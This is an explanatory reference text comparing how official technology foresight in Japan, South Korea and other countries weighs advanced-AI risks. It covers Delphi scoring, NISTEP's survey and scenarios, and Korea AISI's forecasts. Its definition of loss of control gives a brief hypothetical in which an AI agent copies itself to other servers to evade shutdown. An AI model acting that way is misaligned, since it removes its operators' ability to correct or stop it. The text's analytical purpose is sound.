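# How official technology foresight in Japan, South Korea, China, Russia, India and Brazil treats the risks of advanced AI

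## What official technology foresight is, and how to tell whether it treats a risk as a priority

Technology foresight is the organised study, usually at a government's request, of how science and technology may develop over the next ten to thirty years and what to do about it. Governments use it to plan research, industry and security. Japan, South Korea, China, Russia, India and Brazil have all carried out such studies, and Japan's series, which began in 1971, is the longest-running national one. These studies now have to cover advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their expected successors. It is harder to tell how far a study treats the dangers of advanced AI as something to plan for, because it can mention a danger without giving it any weight.

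Japan's foresight institute took its definition of foresight from Ben Martin, a scholar of science policy. Martin, as quoted by Cuhls (2016) in *Shaping the Future*, defines foresight as a systematic attempt to look into the longer-term future of science, technology, the economy and society. Its aim is to find the research areas and technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits". That aim doesn't rule out looking for dangers, but researchers who follow the definition strictly have no particular reason to do so.

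Foresight considers several possible futures and allows for changes in how the whole system works, whereas most forecasting models extend past trends. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British Government Office for Science, points out that these models rest on a fixed view of the system, so they become less reliable the further ahead they run. In practice the two can overlap. Japanese officials long used one word, *yosoku*, for both, and changed the English translation to "foresight" only with their eighth national survey. Cuhls thinks it is a mistake to judge a foresight study by how many of its predictions came true, because a government that reads about an unwelcome development may then prevent it.

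### Who orders it and what for

Foresight agencies normally work for a ministry or a cabinet office. In Japan, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the education and science ministry, runs the national foresight survey about every five years. According to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), a briefing on the twelfth survey, the main purpose is to provide evidence for the Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, Japan's five-year science policy plan. NISTEP also offers the results to funding agencies, universities and companies to use in their own research plans. South Korea's counterpart, the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), scheduled the first-year results of its seventh foresight survey for a forum in May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously*.

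The usual task of technology foresight is to choose where research money should go, and Action Foresight's *Science, Technology and Innovation Foresight (STIF)* quotes the innovation scholar Luke Georghiou to that effect. GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) recommends foresight to civil servants for wider uses: noticing change earlier, building agreement among interested parties and discussing difficult trade-offs openly before they become urgent.

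### The four main methods

A Delphi survey is a questionnaire that the same experts answer at least twice, seeing the group's first results before they answer again. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method. Experts answer separately and anonymously. In the British government's *Drivers of technological needs project*, for instance, panel members could know who else was taking part but not what each of them had said. GO-Science suggests a panel of 12 to 16 people, but more than 4,700 experts contributed to Japan's latest Delphi, according to 客観日本's *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* (2026), a science journalist's account of the final report. The Japanese questionnaire listed 836 topics, and each expert chose which to answer.

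To see how the rounds work, suppose a survey includes the topic "a method for shutting down any AI system that acts against its operators' intentions, in general use", and one hundred experts rate its importance to their country. The organisers score the answers as NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) did: +2 for "very high", +1 for "high", 0 for "neither", −1 for "low" and −2 for "very low".

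In the first round, 30 experts choose "very high", 30 "high", 20 "neither", 15 "low" and 5 "very low". The score is (60 + 30 − 15 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.65. The experts also estimate when the method will be in use. Their median answer is 2040, but 12 answer "never". The organisers send these totals to all 100 experts and repeat the questions. Some experts keep their answers and others move towards the group. In the second round, 30 choose "very high", 45 "high", 17 "neither", 6 "low" and 2 "very low", so the score rises to 0.95. The median is still 2040, and only 5 experts still answer "never".

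The second round gives the ministry a clearer result but leaves fewer pessimists, whose reasons may have been good. NISTEP acknowledges in its own briefing that the method frees people from the influence of rank and authority but can obscure minority opinions. NISTEP asks how important a topic is to Japan at present, when it will become technically possible anywhere in the world, and when it will be in use in Japan. It does not ask how likely or how severe a harm would be, so a high score for a protective technology shows that experts want the protection, but not how great they think the danger is.

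Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change in technology and society. In the version GO-Science describes, each member of a scanning group writes one short article a week about something new, and the group later places the findings on a grid of likelihood against impact. Governments do a great deal of horizon scanning. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, drew on 129 exercises between 2020 and 2025 for *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*. Scanners look for weak signals, which are small or odd developments that may later matter. *第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査*, by the NISTEP researchers 岡村, 小倉 and 黒木 (2025), gives the protection of privacy after death as one example. It uses a separate term, wild card, for an improbable event that would bring a great opportunity or a great threat.

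OECD's *Futures and foresight* explains that practitioners of strategic foresight select signals that challenge an organisation's view of the world, rather than ranking them by their probability of coming true. Scanning is therefore a natural place for foresight to take up a danger such as loss of control over AI, on which experts disagree and past trends offer little guidance.

A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. The classic method combines two major uncertainties. In GO-Science's example, the UK either leads or follows in innovation and nations are either open or closed, and officials ask how a policy would fare in each of the four resulting worlds. NISTEP used a different method for the twelfth survey. According to 岡村 and colleagues, 46 researchers, business people and officials divided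 into four themes and wrote a growth, a collapse and a transformation scenario for each. Forty members of the public commented on drafts. Requiring a collapse scenario makes participants imagine how things could go wrong, but they can still choose the cause.

A megatrend is a long-lasting change, such as ageing or climate change, that forms the background to everything else in a study. Megatrend analysis means identifying these changes and working out how they will affect the study's subject. KISTEP lists five megatrends for 2050, including "AI·digital transformation", demographic change and the climate crisis. Classifying AI this way may affect how people discuss its risks, because they generally ask how to adapt to a megatrend and seldom ask whether a government should hold part of it back.

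Large exercises combine the methods. In Japan's twelfth survey, horizon scanning covered futures that could happen, and the Delphi covered those that experts found plausible. In a further exercise, young people and other citizens described the future they wanted. The scenario writers drew on all three.

### Three kinds of document

Governments write much of what they publish about the long-term future of AI without using these methods. The comparison of the six countries therefore uses three kinds of document, which differ in what they can prove.

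Foresight exercises proper use one or more of the methods above and normally explain how. A danger that appears in one has usually had to compete for space with topics such as batteries, flood control and cancer treatment. Long-range strategies and roadmaps, by contrast, set out what a government intends to do. Officials negotiate the text, which tends to favour goals over doubts, but it can come with funding and legal duties, which a survey cannot. Japan's Basic Plan is a document of this kind. NRF's *Global Insight* (2026), a South Korean research-policy bulletin, listed the Cabinet's adoption of the seventh plan among its May 2026 news from Japan.

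Security and AI-safety bodies are tasked with looking for threats, so their forecasts can be expected to contain some. The choice of threats and the space given to each are better signs of priority. These forecasts often have a short horizon. South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) publishes its forecast every quarter, and its *AI Safety Forecasting Methodology* (2025) gives the purpose as identifying emerging risk factors and helping to form internationally coordinated responses.

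The table lists the main body and document of each kind. Japan, China, Russia and India have no regular public forecast of the last kind, so the final column gives their nearest equivalent, which is a guide, a framework or a strategy.

| Country | Foresight exercise | Long-range strategy or roadmap | Security or AI-safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | NISTEP: 12th Science and Technology Foresight (2026) | Cabinet: 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan (2026) | Japan AI Safety Institute: Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (2024) |
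| South Korea | KISTEP: 7th Science and Technology Foresight (in progress, 2026) | Ministry of Science and ICT: 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan (2023–2027) | Korea AISI: AI Safety Forecast Report (quarterly) |
| China | Chinese Academy of Engineering and National Natural Science Foundation: engineering science and technology strategy to 2035 | State Council: "AI Plus" opinions (2025) | National cybersecurity standards committee (TC260): AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) |
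| Russia | HSE University: Russia 2030 Science and Technology Foresight (2014) | President: National Strategy for AI Development to 2030 (2019, revised 2024) | Security Council: National Security Strategy (2021) |
| India | Technology Information, Forecasting and Assessment Council: Technology Vision 2035 (2016) | NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute: AI for Viksit Bharat (2025) | Ministry of Electronics and IT: India AI Governance Guidelines (2025) |
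| Brazil | Ipea, the federal institute for applied economic research: Brasil 2035 (2017) | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation: Brazilian AI Plan (2024–2028) | Brazilian Intelligence Agency (ABIN): Desafios de Inteligência 2026 (2025) |

"Outside the West" is a loose label for these six countries. Japan and South Korea are allies of the United States and members of the OECD, and Japan also belongs to the G7, the group of large advanced democracies. Any differences between these two and the other four may be due as much to alliances and income as to geography.

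### Three risks, and technological dependence

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere when engineers try to switch it off, and keep working from there. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice also acts against its makers' intentions, but this is an ordinary malfunction rather than loss of control because they can withdraw it.

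Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, where the system does what its user wants. Examples include a criminal group having a model write code to attack a hospital's computer network, and a government flooding a neighbouring country's election with fabricated recordings.

Economic disruption is harm to jobs, wages or whole industries caused by the spread of AI. It can happen even if nobody intends it and every system involved works perfectly. One topic in NISTEP's 2019 survey describes an extreme form, in which AI automates most work and about 30% of the working generation no longer works.

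These categories are close to ones already in official use. A presentation by Korea AISI (2025) follows the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment published in January 2025, in sorting dangers into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. The malfunctions include loss of control, unreliability and bias, and the systemic risks include the labour market, market concentration, privacy and copyright. The Korean categories are broader than those used for the six countries, so a document can discuss "malfunction" at length without mentioning loss of control.

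A fourth concern in many of the documents is technological dependence, which is reliance on AI models, chips or data services that another country controls. The latest quarterly forecast from Korea AISI refers to a case from June 2026, when US export controls led to a temporary suspension of the Mythos models made by the American company Anthropic. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built its work around such a model would be harmed by another government's decision, even if the model itself behaved well. Governments usually propose technological sovereignty as the remedy, meaning a state's ability to build and run key technologies without permission or supply from abroad. Dependence differs from the other three dangers because a country can suffer from it by having too little advanced AI of its own.

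### The priority scale

Four grades describe how a document treats a risk. They are this reference's own, and none of the six governments uses them.

- Absent: the document contains nothing about the risk.
- Mentioned: the risk appears in a sentence or a list, without analysis.
- Examined: the risk has its own survey topic, scenario or chapter.
- Prioritised: the risk ranks near the top of the document's concerns, or the document ties it to a budget, a legal duty or an institution.

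A roadmap with one line about deepfakes mentions misuse, a foresight study with a scenario about AI-assisted cyberattacks examines it, and a strategy that funds a national centre against such attacks gives it priority. A legal duty can look quite modest on paper. For example, South Korea's basic law on AI gives the country's safety institute the task of defining and analysing AI safety risks, according to Korea AISI.

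Each grade applies to one risk in one document. A country's foresight survey may well omit loss of control while its safety institute prioritises it, and averaging the two grades would hide that difference. The top grade is coarse, because a small research grant qualifies for it just as a new agency does. The scale measures attention, so it cannot show whether a document's assessment of the danger is correct or whether anyone acted on it.

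A document's date also matters. HSE University's foresight for Russia appeared in 2014 and India's Technology Vision 2035 in 2016, years before general-purpose chatbots reached the public. If either document doesn't mention loss of control over AI, that is weak evidence of what the Russian or Indian government thinks about the risk now.

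## Japan: AI as a partner society must learn to live with

NISTEP carried out Japan's most recent national foresight survey, its twelfth, between fiscal 2022 and 2024. It published the Delphi results in May 2025 and the final report on 6 March 2026. As 客観日本 points out, NISTEP treats AI and robots in the report as partners, among the many kinds of being that people will live beside in 2050. The participants saw a danger that people may come to depend on AI and lose their creativity and independence. They said much less about AI systems that act against people's wishes.

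### How NISTEP built the survey

NISTEP is small for such a large exercise, so it depends heavily on outside experts and volunteers. It had 43 posts and a budget of about 950 million yen in fiscal 2024, according to *個々人の多様な価値観に基づく「ありたい」未来像の共創* (岡村, 2024).

The work began with horizon scanning. In three surveys from 2020 to 2023, NISTEP asked its network of about 1,600 specialists which technologies they were watching, and received 2,351 answers. From the second survey on, it separated "noteworthy" technologies, which specialists hoped to see realised in their own field, from "sign" technologies, which might never work but would change a great deal if they did. The 2023 survey produced 652 noteworthy technologies and 183 sign technologies.

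To interpret the answers, NISTEP's analysts mapped Japanese research. They converted the descriptions of 73,276 publicly funded projects into strings of numbers, so that projects with similar wording were close together, and then added the specialists' answers to the map. Many of the answers concerned AI, and many of those came from people outside computer science. But the specialists were naming technologies they looked forward to. That kind of question gathers promising ideas from every field, but it isn't a good way to find out what worries people.

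In the visioning step, about 260 people, most of them young, described the future they wanted, and NISTEP condensed their wishes into six visions. One combines challenge with play, another covers safety, security and quality of life, and a third covers region, culture and history. NISTEP used these visions as the starting point for its scenarios, and says it did so to keep technology from determining everything in them.

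The Delphi survey came next. Eight panels with a total of 96 members wrote its 836 topics, which look ahead to 2055. Seven of the panels covered fields of science and technology, as in 2019. The eighth, which was new, dealt with social problems that cut across fields. NISTEP also gave it the job of telling the other panels which values and points of view to consider.

The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024 and the second from 19 August to 25 September, according to *重要技術領域の設定に基づく研究支援* (2025), a set of slides from the education and science ministry (文部科学省). The first round had 6,073 respondents and the second had 4,761. NISTEP analysed only the second-round answers, so the results exclude the views of the 1,312 people who dropped out.

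NISTEP's questionnaire told experts to judge a topic's importance by its contribution to people's happiness and society's prosperity, to solving global problems or to expanding knowledge. They could also choose up to three things that Japan should deal with first to bring the topic about. One option was to abolish, strengthen or create laws and regulations quickly and flexibly, so an expert who wanted strict new rules for powerful AI would have ticked the same box as one who wanted to scrap existing rules. Experts could answer that a topic would never be realised, but if they thought it *should* never be realised, they could only give it a low rating or write a comment of up to 250 characters.

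In the last step, specialists and citizens wrote the scenarios, and NISTEP drew the results of all four steps together in the final report.

### Two scales for importance

NISTEP's 2019 index ranges from −2 to +2. 客観日本 reports the leading topics of the twelfth survey on what it describes as an index from 0 to 2. The scores for the AI topics use a different scale, with a maximum of 100. They come from *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), a conference paper by two NISTEP researchers who searched the institute's database of about 10,000 past and present topics.

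岸本 and 富澤 do not explain how they converted one scale into the other, but three older topics suggest an answer. In NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), technology to relieve the shortage of farm workers has an index of 1.57, an AI system that replaces secretarial work has 0.92, and a standard environment for developing AI software has 0.67. 岸本 and 富澤 list the same topics at 89, 73 and 67. All three fit this formula:

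score out of 100 = (index + 2) ÷ 4 × 100

For the secretarial system, that gives (0.92 + 2) ÷ 4 × 100 = 73. If the formula is right, a score of 50 corresponds to an average answer of "neither", and 75 to an average answer of "high". The match covers only 2019, so for the twelfth survey it is safer to keep the AI topics on the 100-point scale and the overall leaders on the scale that 客観日本 uses, and to compare them by rank.

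### What the experts thought of the AI topics

The number of topics that mention AI has grown quickly. 岸本 and 富澤 searched for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent and found 6 topics in the 2015 survey (0.6% of all topics), 29 in 2019 (4.1%) and 44 in 2025 (5.3%). An earlier wave produced 13 AI topics in the 1987 survey and 14 in 1992, but interest then faded until the 2010 survey had none. The researchers link both waves to booms in AI research. The real numbers are higher because a keyword search misses some topics, such as several from 2019 on machine learning that don't contain the word "AI".

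Most of the 44 topics are practical, such as designing infrastructure, managing farms, preventing medical errors and spotting early signs of disaster. A few concern the dangers of advanced AI or people's relationship with it.

| AI topic in the twelfth survey | Importance (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Using AI to create jobs and halve working hours | 86 |
| Preventing the spread of disinformation | 85 |
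| Social agreement on relations between machines and people | 79 |
| General-purpose AI at or above the level of experts | 79 |
| Measures to respond to a singularity, the birth of AI that surpasses humans | 78 |
| AI that can explain its judgements and the grounds for them | 76 |
| A personal AI dedicated to each individual | 63 |

If the 2019 formula still applies, a score of 78 means that the average expert rated the singularity topic, which covers measures for AI that surpasses humans, slightly above "high". That is striking for a subject that many researchers used to regard as science fiction. A database of what makes food taste good received the same score. Among AI topics, however, 78 is a little below the middle. 岸本 and 富澤 list 43 scores from 2025, with an average of 79 and a median of 80, and 28 of them are higher than 78.

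Small gaps between scores mean little in any case, because experts choose their own topics and a topic can draw few answers. In 2019 more than 5,000 experts completed the second round, but only 77 answered the topic on relations between machines and people. If three of them had each chosen an answer one step higher, the topic's score would have risen by about one point under the formula above.

The singularity topic is also vague about what might go wrong. A government might want such measures because it fears that AI will escape human control, but it might equally fear mass unemployment or a rival country reaching the singularity first. The topic on general-purpose AI does not present such a system as a danger. 岸本 and 富澤 file the topic under "secretary", alongside receptionists, home doctors, private tutors and personal trainers.

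The 2019 version of the topic on machines and people comes closer to the question of control. It described a society that has established a new version of the "three laws" for machines and passed accompanying legislation, so that machines and people coexist cooperatively in a stable social and economic system. The experts of 2019 expected this in 2035, one of the latest dates in its field. Of those who answered, 71% said that putting it into practice would need new or revised laws, and 69% said that it would need work on ethical, legal and social issues. The topic's score rose from 74 in 2019 to 79 in 2025. Scores for several ordinary topics rose by more, including the one on medical errors, which went from 72 to 84, so the increase may or may not reflect growing concern.

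Experts gave higher scores to the two topics on disinformation, which received 85 and 79. Only two AI topics scored above 85. Disinformation is the clearest case of concern about misuse among the AI topics.

One of those two was the topic on jobs, which describes the wide use of AI, robots and other advanced technologies to create new work, make ways of working more varied and halve average working hours. The experts expect this in Japan by 2038. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) found that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys came true at least in part, but this broad average is weak evidence about any one forecast. The subject has changed since 2019, when one topic described a Japan in which about 30% of the working generation no longer works. That topic scored only 62, with a forecast of 2036, and does not appear among the AI topics of 2025. In its place, experts rated an outcome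 that most people would welcome, and the high score does not show whether they expect millions of people to lose their work on the way.

None of the AI topics reached the overall top five. On the index that 客観日本 reports, the leaders were:

- raising the rate at which battery makers reuse resources (1.95)
- managing urban floods caused by sudden downpours and by bands of heavy rain that stay over one place (1.89)
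- detecting in advance that a river embankment is about to give way (1.87)
- preventing intrusion into the control systems of critical infrastructure and cars, and into personal connected devices (1.85)
- forecasting weather and disaster risk in fine detail (1.81)

These priorities reflect Japan's scarce raw materials and frequent floods. They also change with events. In a follow-up survey in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, health and medicine held four of the top ten places, and the score for a sensor that detects infections rose from 1.00 to 1.44. Of the current top five, only protection against intrusion was in the top ten then, at 1.39. Its steady importance shows that Japanese experts take attacks on infrastructure seriously, but the topic does not mention AI, and such attacks need not involve it.

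### Scenarios in which people change more than machines

The scenario writers had more freedom than the Delphi respondents, because they could describe how a danger might unfold. The 46 specialists produced their 12 scenarios over 14 workshops. Eight outside experts and the 40 citizens commented on the drafts, and the citizens again described the future they wanted.

NISTEP adapted its method from the futurist Jim Dator, who sorts stories about the future into growth, collapse, transformation and discipline. In a growth story, expansion continues, as most governments assume it will. In a collapse story, existing systems break down. In a transformation story, technology and people's outlook change so deeply that society becomes something new. In a discipline story, society accepts strict limits to avoid collapse. NISTEP kept the first three types and replaced discipline with a "baseline",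 an account of changes from the past to the present. The choice may have had nothing to do with AI, but it meant that no group had to write a scenario in which Japan holds a technology back.

The specialists first worked out how their theme could lead to growth or collapse, then looked for a path to transformation and the turning points along it. NISTEP gave the themes poetic names.

| Theme | Society after the transformation | Turning point |
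|---|---|---|
| Bonds | People, nature and objects support one another and create a new culture | Can people show solidarity after losing their shared values? |
| Lightning | Connection and play lead to new discoveries | Does a public spirit develop that can link divided communities? |
| Voyage | Everyone helps to design society and takes part to the degree they choose | Do people depend on AI, or use it as a partner in dialogue? |
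| Oasis | People's feelings and intentions shape a diverse society | Does sharing work with AI and robots give people more room in their lives? |

AI is central to two of the four turning points. In the Voyage theme, people move around more and established systems become unstable. If people respond by relying on AI, they lose their creativity and society collapses, but if they use it as something to talk and think with, it can help include people who were previously left out. In the Oasis theme, life has become insecure and people are anxious. Society collapses because its foundations weaken, and the way out depends on whether AI helps people communicate with one another.

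The two main problems NISTEP found across all the themes were social division and whether people could live with AI and robots without damage to human creativity and autonomy. In their closing remarks, the NISTEP researchers list humanity's great challenges, and the one they connect with AI is that it unsettles what it means to be human.

In each of these stories the AI works as intended, and the harm comes from what people stop doing for themselves. People can still switch the AI off, and it doesn't deceive its operators or pursue aims of its own. Nobody uses it to attack a power grid or rig an election, although the "wild cards" available to the writers included a "chaos of conspiracies". The danger is real, and a safety test on the AI model would not detect it, but it differs from loss of control as defined here because people could still change course if they wanted to.

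On the priority scale, the twelfth survey therefore examines misuse, through its topics on disinformation, and economic disruption, mostly as hopes for better work. It only mentions loss of control, which the singularity topic hints at but the scenarios do not discuss.

In the transformed societies that illustrate NISTEP's idea of living with AI, robots do about 70% of the work. People do the other 30%, because society has deliberately left some tasks unautomated to give them room for originality. Caring for others is central to working life. AI helps communities reach agreement, and people make some decisions by direct democracy. Officials test policies on a digital copy of society first. A basic income draws on the intellectual property of people who have died. Some of these features correspond to Delphi topics, and the experts expect a basic income or a similarly new form of social security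 by 2041.

NISTEP calls the whole vision 融境・超境による共生, roughly "coexistence through blending and crossing boundaries". The researchers present it as a step beyond Society 5.0, the Japanese government's existing vision of a human-centred society that combines digital and physical space. Their vision extends coexistence beyond humans to other species, nature, AI and robots.

In the final report, NISTEP translates this into ten functions that science and technology should serve. One is to learn and grow together with other people and AI. For another, on challenge and creativity, NISTEP recommends AI and robots that stop short of full automation. For the function of living in safety, security and good health, 客観日本 gives the example of using AI and robots to monitor people's health, which presents AI as a source of safety. Under harmony with nature, NISTEP calls for technology to measure the well-being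 of many "species", a term that here includes AI and robots.

### Research reviews and the AI Basic Plan

The survey is one of several sources that Japanese officials use. In October 2025 slides on choosing important fields of technology, the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) presents NISTEP's Delphi alongside the work of the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. CRDS analysts follow developments in science and policy in Japan and abroad, identify the main trends and recommend research strategies. Their reviews of AI research treat trustworthy AI as a main trend in its own right, alongside the effort to make systems more capable. The Delphi shows that experts rate explainable AI at 76, and a review can discuss why current systems are hard to explain and which lines of research might help.

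The slides are about strength in research and do not mention the dangers of AI itself. The ministry's officials say Japanese science must be revived to deal with problems of economic security, population decline, energy and resources, and worsening natural disasters. The security measures they call for in important fields are meant to protect research and stop technology from leaking abroad. Their examples of success in AI are a theory of how language models learn from the text in their prompts and a very large earthquake simulation.

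Japan's AI Basic Plan has more authority than either the survey or the reviews. A law passed in 2025 requires the government to draw up such a plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first one that December. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its four policies are to use AI, create it, make it more trustworthy and work together with it. Safety falls under the trustworthiness policy, which includes a stronger role for the Japan AI Safety Institute.

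The plan therefore ties AI safety to an institution, which the survey could not do, and this makes safety in general a priority on the priority scale. Loss of control does not automatically become a priority too, because "trustworthy" is a broad word and a government can spend a great deal on it by working on false answers, bias and privacy. The fourth policy is close to NISTEP's idea of AI as a partner, but the Cabinet wants people to work with AI so that the country recovers its economic strength, whereas NISTEP's scenario writers wanted a society that cares less about competition and efficiency.

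### Is coexistence a good way to think about the danger?

NISTEP's approach is well justified, because most people will use AI at work, at school and at home long before they encounter a system that resists being switched off, if they ever do. Gradual dependence could harm them even if engineers solve every technical problem of control. Safety institutes cannot detect this harm by testing a model, because it develops in the people who use it. The scenarios also include a practical proposal, which is to deliberately leave part of the work to humans so that people keep their skills.

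That proposal may also help with control, although NISTEP does not argue for it on those grounds. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply for twenty years and then starts to behave strangely. Engineers who still run the pumps themselves for part of each month could take over, but those who have only watched a screen probably could not. Deliberately incomplete automation therefore provides a safety margin, and a society that has lost its autonomy in the way *Voyage* warns of would be badly placed to correct an AI system that had gone wrong.

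The main objection to treating AI as a partner is that it assumes AI will keep to an agreed division of labour, which is what most needs to be shown. In NISTEP's transformed society, humans decide that robots will do 70% of the work, and the robots do 70%. The scenario addresses whether people will be wise enough to stop there, but not what would happen if very capable systems, or the companies and states that run them, did not stop. If that is a serious possibility, the quality of the relationship between people and AI is secondary, because people would no longer set its terms.

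Extending moral concern to AI could even make it harder to control. If a society measures the well-being of its robots and counts it in public decisions, shutting one down becomes a moral harm, and some people will object. They may be right if such systems turn out to have interests. Planners therefore need to decide in advance who may switch a system off and on what grounds, which the vision of coexistence does not address.

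One could reasonably argue that this is a job for other bodies, since NISTEP's foresight survey exists to guide research. But the survey feeds into Japan's five-year science plan, and research on how to keep control of advanced AI competes for money with research on batteries and flood defences. Officials who consult the twelfth survey will find detailed reasons to fund batteries and flood defences, but for control of AI they will find only one topic on the singularity, which scored slightly below the middle of the AI list, and no scenario explaining why it might matter.

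## South Korea: general foresight about competitiveness, a separate forecast for AI safety

South Korea divides its foresight on AI between two institutes, whereas Japan's foresight institute covers AI within one large survey. The planning institute KISTEP studies all of science and technology up to 2050, while a policy team at Korea AISI, the country's AI safety institute, analyses news about AI safety every three months. The law sets out how KISTEP's findings feed into the research budget, but it provides no such process for the safety forecasts, and there is little sign that they influence the budget in other ways.

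### KISTEP's foresight and its route to the budget

In South Korea, Article 13 of the Framework Act on Science and Technology requires the government to regularly forecast how science and technology will develop and how society will change as a result. The government must use the results in its science policy and try to develop new technologies based on them. Article 20 assigns the forecasting to KISTEP.

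On paper, a danger that KISTEP identified could receive research funding through a clear series of steps. Every five years the science minister draws up a Basic Plan, which other ministries must follow in their own science plans. The minister then prepares a five-year investment strategy in line with the plan. The government has to respect that strategy when it adjusts research budgets, unless something exceptional happens, such as a change in total public spending.

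However, the Act points the process towards opportunities. It lists 22 items that a Basic Plan must contain, including promising future technologies, new engines of growth and the use of science to solve social problems. None is about harm that technology itself might cause. Article 14 covers harm separately by requiring the government to assess in advance how a new technology will affect the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment. KISTEP carries out these assessments too, so it has a legal basis for examining advanced AI even if a foresight round leaves out its dangers.

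The fourth round, *제4회 과학기술예측조사* (2012), looked ahead to 2035 and started by choosing megatrends, as the current, seventh round does. The seventh round's first results came 14 years later, an average of a little under five years per round. At that pace, the sixth round would have fallen around 2021, and the seventh would be the first that KISTEP has begun since general-purpose chatbots reached the public.

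### AI among the megatrends

KISTEP chose Shin Dongpyeong, the director of its Technology Foresight Center, to present the first-year results of the seventh round at a forum in Seoul on 21 May 2026. Asia Business Daily listed the five megatrends to 2050:

- social change and more varied values
- AI and digital transformation, together with technological innovation
- demographic change and the move to a shrinking society
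- the climate crisis and sustainability
- uncertainty in the global order

AI is the only technology named in the list. KISTEP frames two of the other headings as a crisis and an uncertainty but pairs AI with innovation, so in the list AI looks more like a tool than a threat. The forum's organisers, however, counted the AI transition among several crises hitting the country at once, alongside climate change, an ageing population and great-power competition over technology.

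The programme reflected both views. One speaker was to present a strategy for "human-centered" AI, and another, from an institute for national security, was to cover economic and technological security. Park Byungwon of the Science and Technology Policy Institute was to propose ways of holding society together as technological progress drives people apart and weakens trust. The threats in these talks are to social cohesion and Korea's position among other states. No talk was about AI systems that people cannot stop or criminals who use AI. The five headings are broad enough to cover both dangers in the later years of the round, but neither appears separately in the first-year results.

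*SPRi 디지털 미래기술 전망 2025* (박 and 강, 2025), a report paid for from a science ministry fund, surveyed 21 specialists in three rounds and selected 30 digital technologies expected by 2037. The specialists judged how new and influential each technology was, so a danger could be included only as something to build. Eighteen of the technologies concern AI. They include "trust, risk and security management" for AI, expected by 2027, and deepfake detection, expected by 2031. The list also includes algorithmic warfare, expected by 2031. AI agents appear as systems that work without human intervention, which 박 and 강 describe as an advantage.

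### How Korea AISI makes its forecast

According to Asia Economy, President Yoon Suk Yeol presented his plan for Korea AISI at the Seoul summit. The institute opened six months later, in November 2024, and published the first quarterly forecast in August 2025.

According to the methodology that Korea AISI published with the forecast, research firms and policy specialists with doctorates choose eight to ten news issues a week, spread as evenly as possible across policy, industry, technology and a catch-all category. The specialists agree on five keywords for each issue and link every keyword to the other four, which makes ten links. After three months they join all the links into one network. The first forecast, *AI Safety Forecast Report* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), used 98 articles, which gave 249 keywords and 970 links.

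They then calculated three measures of centrality, or how important a word's position in the network is:

- **Weighted-degree centrality** adds up all of a word's links, including repeated ones. It shows roughly how often the word comes up.
- **Eigenvector centrality** gives more credit for links to words that are themselves well connected. A word's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores.
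- **Betweenness centrality** counts how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. A high score means that the word connects subjects that otherwise have little to do with each other.

A network of two invented articles shows the difference. The first has the keywords "risk", "EU", "act", "standard" and "evaluation", and the second has "risk", "Anthropic", "test", "LLM" (large language model) and "misuse". "Risk" has eight links and every other word has four. Every path from the first article's other words to the second's runs through "risk", so its betweenness is 4 × 4 = 16, while the other words score 0. For the eigenvector measure, give "risk" a score of 1 and each other word a score of y. Every other word has "risk" and three equals as neighbours, and "risk" has eight neighbours, so with λ as the constant of proportionality:

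λy = 3y + 1 and λ = 8y, so 8y² − 3y − 1 = 0 and y ≈ 0.59

"Misuse" and "test" receive identical scores on all three measures, although one is a danger and the other a precaution. Centrality reflects which words occur together in the chosen news, not how likely a harm is or how bad it would be.

A keyword gains four links each time it appears, so dividing its score on the first measure by four gives the approximate number of articles it appeared in. In the first forecast, "risk" scored 68, or about 17 of the 98 articles, and "misuse" scored 16, or about four.

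Finally, an expert group sorts the leading words into policy, industry and geopolitics, and writes a scenario for each. The experts assume that networks change more slowly than their parts, so central words will keep their influence in the near future. The evidence for this is mixed. Of the top 20 words by weighted degree in the first forecast, 12 stayed in the top 20 in the second, but each of the five forecasts so far has had a different top word.

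Korea AISI gives priority to news about the world's AI safety institutes and leaves out developments in South Korea, which limits what the forecasts can show.

### Which risks come out on top

Jang and colleagues wrote the second issue, and Korea AISI announced the third in *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026). Korea AISI published the fourth in May 2026 and the fifth in September.

| Forecast | News covered | Leading word | Subjects of the three scenarios |
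|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | May–July 2025 | Risk | International rules; testing by companies; rivalry between states |
| November 2025 | August–October 2025 | United States | Regulation; company safety frameworks; fragmentation and security |
| February 2026 | November 2025–January 2026 | Regulation | Regulation; company safety frameworks; fragmentation and security |
| May 2026 | February–April 2026 | Governance | Evaluation; behaviour of AI agents; shared responsibility |
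| September 2026 | May–July 2026 | AI safety institutes | Cooperation between institutes; a race to secure AI agents; safety as national security |

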